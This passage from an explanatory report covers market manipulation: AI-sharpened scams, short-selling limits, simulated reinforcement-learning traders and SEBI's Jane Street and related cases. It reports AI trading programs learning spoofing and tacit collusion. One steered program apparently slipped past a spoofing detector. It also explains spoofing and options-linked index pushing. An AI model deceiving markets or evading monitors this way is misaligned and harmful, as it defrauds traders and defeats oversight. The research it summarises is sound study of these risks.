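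The AI versions of the scams changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The researchers used AI tools to correct the grammar and sharpen the pitch of one scam and to make a video testimonial for another, while the third promised profits from an AI trading algorithm. Part of the effect may therefore come from enthusiasm for AI as an investment. Participants also had to invest and had little to lose, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to how people would behave with their savings.

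The experiment measures fraud, not price manipulation, because its scams involved no market price. It is evidence that AI lowers D, the cost of deceiving people, or raises the number of people deceived with the same effort.

### Is low sophistication a national trait?

Investors' schooling differs a good deal between markets. The share-split study cites a survey in which about a third of Chinese retail investors had not finished high school. Among the German bank's clients, 7 per cent held a doctorate, compared with 1.5 per cent of the German population. Nearly 8 per cent of the bank's clients still joined a pump-and-dump.

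The Canadian results suggest that AI may weaken any protection financial knowledge gives. Against the conventional scams, people who answered all three knowledge questions correctly invested $3,930, and those who answered none correctly invested $5,104. Against the AI-enhanced scams, the figures were $5,379 and $5,789, so the gap shrank from about $1,170 to $410. People who already held investments also lost their advantage over those who did not. Informed people may have relied partly on clumsy writing to spot scams. The subgroups were small and the Behavioural Insights Team treats the comparison as exploratory, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

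The German and Chinese buyers were more often men, traded a lot, and had a poor record on other shares. Wealth protected people in both countries. The effect of experience is less clear, since new accounts were more common among the Chinese buyers but less common among the German ones. This may be because the German promoters were selling penny stocks, which few beginners look for, while a share split in an ordinary listed company in China could attract anyone.

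The evidence therefore points more to a type of easily deceived trader, found in both rich and emerging markets, than to people in some countries being more gullible. Markets differ in how much of the trading these people do and in how many others are ready to trade against them.

### The people who bet against a false price

Someone who knows that a share is overpriced can profit by selling it short, which also pushes the price back towards its true value. Suppose a share worth $10 trades at $11 after a promotion. A trader borrows 1,000 shares, sells them for $11,000 and buys them back for $10,000 once the truth comes out. Economists call this arbitrage when the profit is close to certain, but here it is far from certain.

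The trader pays a fee to the lender and crosses the bid-ask spread twice. With a 2 per cent spread and an illustrative fee of 20 per cent a year, the trader keeps $240 of the original $1,000 profit if the correction takes three months, and loses $310 if it takes six. The price may also climb to $15 first, and a trader who can't put up more cash must then buy back the shares at a loss of $4,000. A share can stay overpriced if the overpricing is smaller than the cost of betting against it.

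If finding out that the story is false also takes $1,000 of someone's time, a $240 profit does not justify the research, and a larger bet on a thin stock would itself push the price down. AI could cut the sceptic's research costs as it cuts the promoter's writing costs, but the lending fee, the spread and the price impact would remain.

Analysts mostly write for funds, which can't put much money into tiny companies, so few analysts follow those companies. A fund that already owns an overpriced stock can sell it without borrowing shares, but only until it has none left. Chinese institutions' net sales around suspicious share splits from 2013 to 2015 equaled about seven days of normal trading. Across the longer sample, the inflated prices still took more than a year to come down.

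Short selling could not correct the remaining mispricing. China banned it entirely until 2010, and restrictions in 2016 still ruled it out for nearly 70 per cent of stocks. Even without a ban, an 11 per cent fall over 15 months would have earned a short seller only about 9 per cent a year, so a lending fee above that rate would have wiped out the profit. Hedge funds also could not easily buy every stock except the suspicious ones and sell index futures against them. Fund employees told the researchers that pessimistic investors, who had no other way to bet on a fall, kept the futures too cheap.

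Informed traders may make the distortion worse, because a trader who recognises a pump-and-dump but cannot bet against it still has a reason to join. The share-split study suggests that buying after a suspicious split and selling before the fall could pay better than staying away, and the Chinese business press compared the practice to a game of hot potato. In Germany, people who bought early in a campaign did better than those who bought late.

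Restrictions on short selling do not produce false prices by themselves. State-owned Chinese companies split their shares under the same rules, and their share prices did not fall back afterwards, probably because their managers had little to gain from a temporary rise. The proportion of suspicious splits also grew after China began to allow some short selling in 2010.

The thinnest stocks can seldom be borrowed anyway, so a ban on short selling should cost investors most in shares that trade heavily enough for somebody to lend them. These are also the shares in which a promoter with a large following can sell the most.

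## Trading algorithms that learn to mislead other traders

Many professional traders judge where a price is heading from the balance of waiting bids and offers, so orders alone can mislead them, without the stories that promoters use. A computer program whose only goal is profit may start spoofing without anyone suggesting it if other traders react to its orders.

### How a program arrives at spoofing

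In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a profit or a loss, and gradually favours the actions that paid. In a simple version, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step:

New estimate = old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × value of the next situation − old estimate)

α sets how far one result shifts the estimate, γ (slightly below one) discounts later profits, and the value of a situation is the estimate for its best action. An action that earns nothing can therefore come to look valuable. Suppose a program that owns shares places a large bid it doesn't need. Half the time the price then rises and the program can sell for a profit of $500, and otherwise nothing happens. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for placing the bid climbs towards $225.

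Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a program would learn to mislead the 1,010 other traders in a simulated stock market. A thousand of them traded on private estimates of the share's value, and the other ten were high-frequency traders that predicted the next price move from imbalances in the order book. At each step, Byrd's program received a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether it could sell them at its profit target. It could buy or sell at once, place bids slightly below the market price, cancel them, replace them or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each sale, minus a small charge for every order.

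Byrd trained the program for ten simulated days, measured its results over ten more, and repeated the experiment ten times. A separate neural network, trained on examples from a hand-written spoofing program, scored the trading program's behaviour from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

| Version of the program | Its average daily profit | Average daily result of nine order-book traders | Spoofing score |
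|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.00 |
| Can also place and cancel waiting bids | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.76 |
| Same, but steered away from spoofing | $21,871 | −$83,964 | 0.04 |

The program learned to spoof with profit as its only goal, but Byrd's list of actions contained every step of a spoofing scheme, so the program only had to find the profitable sequence. It occasionally lost very large amounts, probably when other traders filled its false bids.

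The amounts in the table are averages per trader. Together the ten order-book traders lost about $7 million a day. The program kept less than 1 per cent of that, and the rest went to the thousand traders who relied on their own estimates of value. These losses are unrealistic, because a real firm losing $750,000 a day would soon switch off its software, whereas Byrd's order-book traders kept being misled in the same way.

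In the steered version, the program became less likely to choose an action if it would make its recent orders look like spoofing to the neural network. It still earned more than 50 times as much as the version that could only buy, sell or wait, but the order-book traders lost 47 times as much as they did against that version. The program may therefore have found a way to mislead them that the network did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that such guidance can only prevent behaviour it recognises.

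### Learning to profit from price impact

A program can also learn to manipulate a price through real trades, without deceiving anyone. Tsaknaki and colleagues designed a market where a round trip can be profitable because each trade permanently moves the price by an amount that depends on the trade's size to the power of 0.1, a much flatter curve than the square-root law. Their program traded in 21 steps and had to end with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one.

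Its competitor was a trader who knew the form of the impact formula but had to estimate the numbers in it from past orders. The table gives average profits per round trip, in the simulation's currency, multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with the true formula | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Optimiser, numbers estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
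| Optimiser, numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 practice rounds | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Estimation errors made the optimiser perform badly. With 500 orders and medium volatility, the estimated exponent was 0.79 instead of 0.1, so the optimiser based its trades on an inaccurate model of the market. The learning program did not estimate the exponent, and it made a small but statistically reliable profit at medium and low volatility. With ten times as much data, the optimiser outperformed the learning program only when volatility was low.

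At high volatility, no method made a reliable profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues based this level on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, and their medium and low levels are about a sixth and an eighth of it. The learning program therefore succeeded only when prices were far calmer than those of a large US stock. Even at medium volatility, the profit from one round trip typically varied by about 15 times its average, so a trader would need nearly a thousand round trips to be confident that the profit was not luck.

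Longer schemes have also emerged from training. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, simulated one large trader and 20,000 small investors who tend to buy after prices rise, under rules modelled on China's stock market. They trained the large trader with an evolutionary method that keeps the variants that end with the most money. It developed a cycle of about 222 trading days, in which it bought for 26 days, traded with itself for 38 days to push the price up, sold over 130 days and then waited for the price to settle.

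The average return was 37.7 per cent over 2,000 trading days, or about 4 per cent a year, which is modest given the risk of prison. Zhou and colleagues assumed that self-trading raises the price, but removing that effect slightly increased the profit. In their equations, the price cycle disappeared when they made impact proportional to order size, but survived when they removed small investors' demand. This fits Huberman and Stanzl's theorem about permanent impact, since price changes in the simulation are nearly permanent, fading by only about 1 per cent a day. Much of the profit may therefore come from the assumed pricing rule rather than from other people's mistakes.

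### Spoofing when the order book is thin

The most direct test of how liquidity affects spoofing comes from Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. Their simulated market has 24 ordinary traders, one market maker and one spoofer, and they averaged the results over 40,000 runs. Half of the ordinary traders ignore the order book and trade on the asset's estimated value and their own preferences. The other half estimate the chance that a bid at a given price will succeed, using recent orders:

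Chance = (T + S) ÷ (T + S + U)

The estimated chance that a bid at a given price will be filled is (T + S) / (T + S + U), where T is the number of bids at or below that price that led to a trade, S is the number of sell offers at or below it, and U is the number of unfilled bids at or above it. If T is 3, S is 2 and U is 1, the chance is 5 in 6, or 83 per cent.

Each time the spoofer acts, it places a false bid for 200 units just below the best bid and a real offer to sell one unit. If nobody fills the false bid, U can rise to 201 for lower prices, and the estimated chance that a bid at those prices will be filled falls to about 2 per cent. The order-book traders therefore bid more, and the spoofer sells to them at the higher price.

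The spoofer mainly has to decide how much to ask for its real unit. Gu and colleagues compared three ways to choose how far above the asset's estimated value to set this price: one tick (the smallest price step), the best fixed distance found by trial, and a distance that a reinforcement-learning program chose at each step. The false bid was the same in all three, so the program had to learn only how to profit from spoofing, not how to spoof. The second and third earned much more than the first, especially in illiquid markets.

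The researchers varied liquidity by changing the market maker's quotes. It always posted eight bids and eight offers, with 16, 64 or 256 ticks between its best bid and best offer, and 10, 50 or 100 ticks between one order and the next. Each cell in the table gives the spoofer's best asking price, in ticks above estimated value, and the increase in its profit from acting about every 50 time steps instead of every 167.

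| Distance between best bid and offer | Gap of 10 | Gap of 50 | Gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ticks | 10 ticks; 34.5% | 40 ticks; 26.5% | 100 ticks; 20.6% |
| 64 ticks | 40 ticks; 32.7% | 80 ticks; 21.1% | 110 ticks; 16.4% |
| 256 ticks | 100 ticks; 14.2% | 110 ticks; 18.7% | 140 ticks; 12.6% |

In the most liquid market (top left), the spoofer could barely move the price, so it did best by selling often at a small profit. In the least liquid market (bottom right), it earned more by asking 140 ticks above the estimated value, even though it made fewer sales. Spoofing was substantially more profitable in the less liquid markets and did more harm to the traders who read the order book.

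Speed mattered less in thin trading because profit depended more on the price of each sale than on the number of sales. If this holds in real markets, a spoofer in a thin market could do without much of the expensive technology that high-frequency firms use. But the figures are percentages of different amounts, and spoofing earned more in the illiquid markets, so the difference in money may be smaller than it looks.

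Traders who ignored the order book gained from spoofing in all nine settings. The deceived traders bid more, so others could sell to them at higher prices. As in Byrd's simulation, the losses fell on traders who used the order book. In real markets, many of these would be professional firms and their programs. A small saver who seldom looks at the order book might lose little from this kind of manipulation, or even gain by selling at the right moment.

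The market maker protected the order-book traders in two ways. First, its sell offers near the asset's value raised S, so a modest bid still seemed likely to succeed. Offers that nobody took also made those traders expect to sell for less, which pushed the price down. Second, it competed with the spoofer. If the spoofer raised other traders' bids, the market maker's cheaper offers sold first, so the spoofer had to lower its asking price. This cut the spoofer's profit and partly undid the deception.

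A thin order book is also risky for the spoofer. When a market maker's bids are better than the false bid, sellers trade with the market maker first. When there are few such bids, the false bid is more likely to trade, leaving the spoofer with unwanted units. This hurt slow spoofers most in the less liquid markets.

The nine simulated markets differed in the market maker's quotes, but all had the same 24 traders, who arrived equally often. A share that trades a few times a day may have no order-book traders to deceive. The simulated order-book traders also never learned that large bids tend to vanish, and no regulator fined the spoofer. Williams and Skrzypacz included both suspicion and punishment in their theory and predicted the most spoofing at intermediate liquidity.

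### What real order records show

Real records that identify traders are rare, since exchanges publish orders without names. *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* (Brogaard, Li and Yang, 2023) uses coded trader identities for 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. It counts an order as likely spoofing if the same trader had placed a smaller order in the opposite direction within the previous second, and cancelled the larger order within a second after the smaller one traded or was withdrawn. The larger order also had to improve on the best price, and the trader must not have traded in its direction during that second.

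The average stock had 128 such attempts a day, of which five succeeded, meaning the genuine order traded. Successful spoofing was more common in stocks with higher trading costs, but also in larger and more heavily traded ones. It was most common where prices were moderately efficient, much as Williams and Skrzypacz had predicted. The strict criteria probably miss a lot of spoofing. They may also include some honest trading, because order records don't show intent.

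Brogaard and colleagues excluded penny stocks and any day on which a stock traded less than $1 million, so their sample would have left out Stock A, the earlier example that trades $200,000 a day. The study supports the idea of a middling target among reasonably active shares, but it doesn't cover the thinnest ones. It also predates most reinforcement learning in trading, so it measures automated spoofing by people who probably intended it.

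Brogaard and colleagues estimated the causal effect of spoofing by studying the days after the SEC announced manipulation cases, when spoofing fell in Canadian stocks that also had a US listing compared with those that did not. They found that spoofing widened bid-ask spreads, increased volatility and made prices less accurate. Traders who ignore the order book still pay the wider spread, and this cost could outweigh the gains that such traders made in the simulations.

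Heavy trading doesn't remove the opportunity to spoof. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) studied the two most traded currency pairs on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a neural network to predict price movements over the next second from the size and position of new orders. They then calculated whether a spoofer could have expected to profit from each large order, and found that 31 per cent of these orders could have spoofed the market. The study doesn't show how many of them were actual spoofing, but it suggests that a deep order book gives only partial protection.

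### When only a few programs trade

A market can be vulnerable to manipulation because it has few traders, even if they have plenty of money. The IMF describes a simulation by Fan, Pelger and Yu in which every trader is a reinforcement-learning program and one has more information than the others. The informed program always has one-eighth of the market's buying power, and the others, up to 12 of them, split the rest equally. When there are more of these other programs, the informed one is less able to manipulate the price, which stays closer to the asset's true value.

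Manipulation was easiest when the informed program traded with two uninformed ones. It could start a price rise, which the others prolonged, creating a small bubble. Total buying power stayed the same when the number of traders changed, so that number explains the difference. A small exchange where two or three brokers handle most orders would resemble this market, but real brokers know one another and may be quicker than a program to suspect a rival.

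Programs can also distort prices by trading too little. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, several Q-learning programs know what an asset is worth and trade it in a market based on Kyle's model. If they all buy heavily when it is underpriced, the price rises at once and they earn little. If they all hold back, the price stays too low and each of them earns more. The programs learned to hold back without communicating, in two different ways:

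| | Threat of punishment | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Prices track value poorly and there is little noise trading | Prices track value well, or there is a lot of noise trading |
| Why programs hold back | A large price move triggers a spell of aggressive trading that cuts everyone's profits | Programs drop aggressive strategies after bad luck |
| Who mostly pays | Investors who ignore news about the asset's value | Noise traders |
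| Effect of less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |

The threat of punishment works only if the programs can detect from the price that one of them has stopped colluding. Heavy noise trading hides this. Dou and colleagues proved that punishment cannot sustain collusion when noise trading is heavy or prices are efficient, even among perfectly rational traders.

Biased learning can lead trading programs to collude without any threat. A program that loses money on a good aggressive strategy through bad luck may never try it again, so it never learns that the strategy was good. If it makes money through good luck, it keeps using the strategy, and the lucky result gradually averages out. Aggressive strategies have the most variable results, so programs are most likely to abandon them. All the programs end up cautious and earn more than they would in real competition. Dou and colleagues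 call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

In their theory, collusion by threat is easier when there are fewer informed traders, and the market becomes less liquid and its prices less accurate. Such collusion is more likely in a medium-sized market where a handful of firms run similar software than in neglected stocks. Neglected stocks seem to fit the theory, since they have few informed traders and often little noise trading, but collusion takes at least two programs, and trading a stock with $200,000 in daily volume may not earn enough to support even one. The simulations gave every program the same algorithm and settings, which made collusion easier but was not essential to it.

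In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. He has a point about the language, and without intent the programs' behaviour also falls outside Pirrong's definition of manipulation. But investors on the other side of the trades would still lose money because of the inaccurate prices.

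### How automated trading can protect thin markets

Most research on real markets finds that algorithmic trading increases liquidity. Aldridge reviews studies in which it narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. The IMF draws a similar conclusion from research including a 2021 study by Boehmer, Fong and Wu, but adds that short-term volatility increased. Programs can update their quotes faster than people, so they run less risk of trading at an outdated price and can offer better prices.

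More waiting orders make a price harder to push, as Gu and colleagues' market maker did. A narrower spread, however, makes manipulation cheaper, because manipulators pay the spread too. If stock A's spread fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a promoter's cost of crossing it would halve. Automation therefore protects a thin stock best if it adds waiting orders as well as narrowing the spread.

In 2020 Taiwan, which the index provider MSCI classifies as an emerging market and the IMF as an advanced economy, replaced its stock exchange's auctions every few seconds with continuous trading, which suits fast programs. According to Aldridge, a study by Lee and colleagues found that liquidity and the accuracy of prices improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies but only marginally for large ones. However, fast traders received a disproportionate share of the benefits, and private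 investors' losses in the shares of smaller companies grew. Changes that make a market harder to manipulate can therefore still increase private investors' losses.

The improvement may also disappear when investors need it most. The IMF's analysis of 235 US stocks found that sudden price jumps specific to one company became rarer between 2007 and 2024, and were more common in stocks with wide spreads. But trading firms often program their algorithms to reduce risk or shut down in very volatile markets. If an exchange depends on two or three of these firms, a manipulator could find the order book nearly empty when prices are very volatile.

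The IMF sets out two scenarios for AI in algorithmic trading. In the favourable one, trading programs cope with a wider range of conditions, withdraw less often under stress, and improve access and liquidity, including in emerging markets. In the unfavourable one, AI spreads algorithmic trading, and with it the risk of sudden withdrawal, to more assets and countries, and closer links between markets carry shocks from one to another. The IMF considers the overall effect on financial stability highly uncertain. Both scenarios could occur in the same small market, with better prices on most days and worse ones in a crisis.

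### Who uses these programs

The IMF estimated in 2024 that algorithms handled about 70 per cent of US share trading and a smaller proportion in other regions. Few of them resembled the learning programs in the simulations. Firms mostly used advanced AI to produce a signal for an existing system, and most market participants the IMF consulted were uncomfortable with software that trades without human oversight. The Dutch regulator still found little fully autonomous trading by AI agents in 2026.

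Reinforcement learning is in commercial use. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it, and that large online platforms promote trading bots that use it. Private investors also have language-model agents, such as those in Robinhood accounts, and false headlines can easily fool these agents. The evidence that a learning program can manipulate a market by itself comes from simulations, not real markets. Real order records do show that automated spoofing happens and does harm.

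It is unclear who uses trading algorithms that learn on small exchanges, since the best-documented users in 2025 and 2026 are in the United States and Europe. Costs and data favour large markets. In survey results that the IMF analysed, investment managers saw the most value in AI for heavily traded assets. Some of the people the IMF consulted expected large emerging markets to adopt the technology differently from less significant ones.

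A learning program would also struggle to get enough practice in a thin market. Tsaknaki and colleagues' program made 10,500 trades while it learned. That is about a year and a half of all the trading in a share that trades 30 times a day, and the program's own orders would have moved the price throughout. Its owner could train it in a simulation instead, but would then need an accurate model of a market that produces little data. Firms are therefore more likely to use learning programs first in heavily traded emerging markets, such as India's.

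## India's cash and options markets, 2023 to 2026

On 17 January 2024, options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, had 353 times the turnover of the shares themselves. India is an emerging market, but its trading is not thin. India's securities regulator, SEBI, alleges that the US trading firm Jane Street moved the index through the smaller share market to profit in the larger options market. SEBI made the allegation in an interim order in July 2025, before the firm had a hearing. The National Stock Exchange of India circulated the order in *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

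### Why a loss on the shares can be worth taking

On the day it expires, a call option pays the amount by which the index stands above an agreed level, called the strike, and a put option pays the amount by which it stands below. A batch of Bank Nifty options expired on 17 January 2024, and turnover that day was as follows (a crore is 10 million):

| Market | Turnover (₹ crore) |
|---|---|
| Shares of the 12 banks | 29,225 |
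| Futures on those shares | 43,589 |
| Futures on the index | 32,607 |
| Options on the index, in cash equivalent | 10,317,127 |

The cash equivalent of an option is the value of the shares that would gain or lose as much when the index moves slightly, and it is much larger than the option's price. In SEBI's example, ₹1 spent on options one day from expiry buys the same exposure as ₹100 of shares. At that rate, buyers would have paid about ₹103,000 crore for the options, still 3.5 times the turnover in the shares.

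About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, while 4,675 traded shares in all three of the largest banks. The second count leaves out anyone who traded only one or two of the banks, but the difference is still very large. Most options traders rely on the index for a price but don't help set it.

A trader who has lost ₹60 crore on shares can recover it with an options position equivalent to ₹1,000 crore of shares if the index moves by 6 per cent. With a position equivalent to ₹30,000 crore, the index needs to move by only 0.2 per cent. Few markets could absorb the larger position in a day, but Bank Nifty options could.

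### 17 January 2024, step by step

HDFC Bank, a heavyweight in the index, had published disappointing results the evening before. Bank Nifty opened at 46,574, down 3.2 per cent. SEBI describes Jane Street's trading that day in this way:

1. **9:15 to 9:22.** The firm bought ₹572 crore of shares and share futures in the six largest banks, and the index rose by about 600 points to 47,177. Over the same minutes it sold calls and bought puts, which added ₹8,751 crore of exposure to a fall in the index.
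2. **Up to 11:47.** Its purchases for the morning reached ₹4,370 crore, made up of ₹1,852 crore of shares and ₹2,518 crore of futures. In nearly all the banks it accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of trading. It increased its bearish options exposure by ₹32,115 crore, to ₹39,426 crore.
3. **11:49 to the close at 15:30.** It sold ₹1,859 crore of shares and ₹3,513 crore of futures, about ₹1,000 crore more than it had bought.
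4. **The result.** The index closed at 46,064. Jane Street lost ₹61.6 crore on the day's trading in shares and futures and made ₹734.9 crore on Bank Nifty options, about $76 million at the exchange rate of October 2026.

The index had to fall only 0.19 per cent for the bearish exposure added that morning to cover the loss. It fell 2.4 per cent between 9:22 and the close.

Traders on the other side could lose a lot in a few hours. A put with a strike of 47,000 rose from ₹121.55 at 9:22 to ₹935.80 a minute before the close, while the call with the same strike fell from ₹308.05 to ₹0.30. SEBI argues that Jane Street's purchases misled small traders into selling puts too cheaply and paying too much for calls.

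### The wider allegation

SEBI started looking at Jane Street in April 2024, after press reports about a lawsuit in New York in which the firm accused a rival, Millennium, of using its secret strategy for Indian options. SEBI later ranked Jane Street's trading days by profit on Bank Nifty options and took the top 30, of which 19 were expiry days. After closer analysis, it kept 17 of these and added one from its earlier review. It then added three days from May 2025 that involved options on Nifty, an index of 50 large companies.

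| Alleged pattern | Days | Options profit (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying bank shares and futures, then selling them later the same day | 15 | 3,914 |
| Pushing Bank Nifty towards the close | 3 | 560 |
| Pushing Nifty towards the close | 3 | 370 |

SEBI calls about ₹4,843 crore ($503 million) of Jane Street's gains unlawful. On 15 days, Jane Street lost ₹199.7 crore on shares and futures, or about ₹1 for every ₹20 it made on options.

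A trader can profit from pushing the index near the close without misleading anyone, because the closing level decides what the options pay. According to SEBI, Jane Street sold ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures in the last hour of trading on 10 July 2024, while its bearish options exposure grew to ₹44,154 crore. At that exposure, each 0.1 per cent fall in the closing index was worth about ₹44 crore to the firm. The May 2025 trades came three months after the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned the firm to stop such trading.

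Picking days by profit can mislead because it finds the days on which a bet succeeded, whether or not the bet was lawful, and misses any on which the same pattern lost money. SEBI responds that it used profits only to choose which days to examine and that its conclusions rest on the trades. The alleged gains are about a tenth of the ₹43,289 crore that Jane Street made on Indian index options between January 2023 and March 2025.

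### Jane Street's answer

Jane Street denies manipulation. In a letter to SEBI in August 2024, it explained the trades as a way to "remove unwanted delta" or "manage overall delta". Delta is the exposure that the cash equivalent measures. If a firm's options give it a larger bet against the index than it wants, it can buy shares to offset part of that bet, which would explain the morning's purchases.

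This explanation is harder to apply to the afternoon. By SEBI's figures, the bearish exposure kept growing, from ₹39,426 crore at 11:47 to a peak of ₹46,621 crore at about 13:53. Someone trying to reduce that exposure would have bought shares, but Jane Street was selling them. The explanation could still hold if the firm had offsetting positions that SEBI's figures omit.

The option prices SEBI published give the firm a better defence for the opening minutes. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike amounts to buying the index at the strike plus the call price minus the put price. At the end of the first minute, the call at 47,000 cost ₹479.90 and the put ₹144.90, which implied an index level of 47,335. The level based on share prices was 46,814, 521 points lower.

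A trader who saw this gap could buy the cheap shares and sell the index through options, which is ordinary arbitrage. Jane Street traded in those directions, and by 9:22 the gap was about 10 points. The call also became cheaper over those minutes as the index rose, although SEBI's theory is that the purchases made calls expensive. But arbitrage doesn't explain why Jane Street's new options exposure was 15 times its purchases, because an arbitrageur buys and sells equal amounts.

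SEBI's main evidence that the trades moved prices is also weaker than it looks. SEBI took the difference between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it, then added up the differences. For ICICI Bank's shares on the morning of 17 January, the sum was +₹1,653 for Jane Street and −₹1,659 for everyone else, while the share price fell only from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75. Across the index, Jane Street's sum came to more than 49,000 points, more than the index's own value.

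Such sums can grow without any change in the price. Suppose a share has a bid of ₹100 and an ask of ₹100.05. An impatient buyer who pays the ask and an impatient seller who accepts the bid take turns, trading a thousand times each. The buyer's sum is then about +₹50 and the seller's about −₹50, but the price is where it started. The method shows that Jane Street was an impatient buyer in the morning and an impatient seller in the afternoon, which is relevant to its motives, but it does not measure how far the firm moved the index.

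The square-root law gives a rough estimate of how Jane Street's purchases affected prices. The firm bought ₹1,091 crore of ICICI Bank's shares and futures that morning, about 12 per cent of total market trading in them while the firm was active that day. With Y = 1 and an assumed daily volatility of 1.5 per cent, purchases of that size would raise the price by about 0.5 per cent. If the index moved by the same proportion, the rise was worth about ₹170 crore on the options exposure added that morning. That is nearly three times the loss on the shares and futures, so the scheme SEBI describes could have been profitable. It is also less than a quarter of the day's options profit, and most of the remaining profit probably came from a market that was falling anyway.

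Jane Street's lawyer argued before the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that the bank shares rose and fell regardless of the firm's trading, and that they rose when it sold. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports this argument and says the firm has not resumed trading in India. The firm's selling could still have affected prices, since the shares might have risen more without it.

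Jane Street also told the tribunal that two earlier reviews had found no evidence of manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). The exchange reported in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department reported a month later. Both reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January 2024, the day SEBI's case relies on most, but at least five of the 21 days fall after that period. The firm has asked for the two bodies' correspondence and for the complaint that, it says, led SEBI to set up a new team in December 2024. SEBI says it set up the team because of unusual volatility and very large positions on expiry days.

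The tribunal has so far heard argument only about documents and has not ruled on the allegations. Jane Street wants full order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026). On 7 October 2026 the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared beyond its legal duty (Business Standard, *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty*, 2026).

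The tribunal reserved its order on 21 October, as Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports. SEBI says that it has handed over everything it relied on and that the counterparties' names are irrelevant because it alleges no collusion with them. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. Jane Street has deposited the ₹4,843 crore in escrow, which lifted the trading ban, and SEBI's investigation continues.

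### Smaller shares and smaller gains

On 16 September 2026 SEBI issued an interim order against two related Indian firms, Prrsaar Sampada (a registered broker) and Chaubara Eats. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes the alleged method, in which the firms placed large options orders above and below the market price and left them open. They then alternately bought and sold futures on the same share, and the resulting price moves filled the options orders at a profit. The case covers trading in 23 shares between December 2025 and June 2026. SEBI froze ₹28.12 crore of alleged gains and barred the firms and four people from the market until they deposit the money.

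The targets were relatively small and illiquid, among the 100 smallest of about 211 shares on which the exchange offers derivatives. But they included Swiggy, a food-delivery company, and Hindustan Zinc, and were larger than the thousands of companies on India's exchanges that are too small to have options. The prices of these mid-sized shares are easier to move than those of the largest companies, and the shares are still large enough to have linked contracts through which a manipulator can profit from the move.

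Surveillance alerts at the exchange and SEBI flagged the firms' unusually large gains on options alongside losses on futures in the same shares. Prrsaar stopped trading for its own account after the exchange questioned it in February and March 2026, and investigators later found a similar pattern at Chaubara.

SEBI's case against the stockbroker Patel Wealth Advisors concerns spoofing, which doesn't require trading in a linked market. In its *Confirmatory Order in the matter of M/s Patel Wealth Advisors Private Limited*, dated 11 February 2026, SEBI alleges that the firm placed large orders far from the market price and showed their full size. According to the order, the firm then traded in the opposite direction through orders that showed only part of their size, and cancelled most of the large ones. SEBI counted 292 instances in 173 securities, half of them in shares and half in derivatives.

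Patel Wealth Advisors replied that it had traded in highly liquid securities, that SEBI had not proved it intended to cancel its orders, and that SEBI had counted only the profitable instances. The exchange had given the firm only a strict warning 12 days before SEBI first acted. SEBI answered that the firm had given no reason for repeatedly cancelling large orders, and that the law lets SEBI recover gains without subtracting losses. SEBI confirmed the ban on the firm trading for its own account but let the directors trade again. It describes its findings as tentative.

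| | Jane Street | Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats | Patel Wealth Advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the alleged profit arose | Index options | Options on single shares | The same security as the false orders |
| Extent | 21 days | 23 shares | 292 instances |
| Alleged gain | ₹4,843 crore | ₹28.12 crore | ₹3.23 crore |
| Average | ₹231 crore a day | ₹1.2 crore a share | ₹110,000 an instance |

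The alleged gains are largest where the linked contract is largest, not where the shares are thinnest. SEBI put the gains of the family that ran the 82-stock tips ring at about ₹20 crore, less than a tenth of Jane Street's average alleged gain for a single day. Market size can't explain the whole difference, because the firms also differ greatly in capital and skill.

### What small traders lose

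In September 2024 SEBI reported that 93 per cent of the more than 10 million individuals who traded Indian share and index derivatives had lost money over the three years to March 2024. In July 2025 it reported that individuals' combined net losses had risen from ₹74,812 crore in the year to March 2024 to ₹105,603 crore in the following year, when 91 per cent of individual traders lost money.

The manipulation that SEBI alleges would explain little of individual traders' losses. Even if all of the ₹4,843 crore that Jane Street allegedly made from it had come from individuals, that amount would equal less than 3 per cent of their losses over those two years. The firm's total profit on index options, most of which SEBI has not challenged, would equal about a quarter of those losses. SEBI studied only selected expiry days and has suggested that many more may deserve investigation, so the alleged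 amount could grow. But even without manipulation, most small traders would probably have lost money to trading costs and better-equipped firms.

### Automated trading, but no allegation of AI

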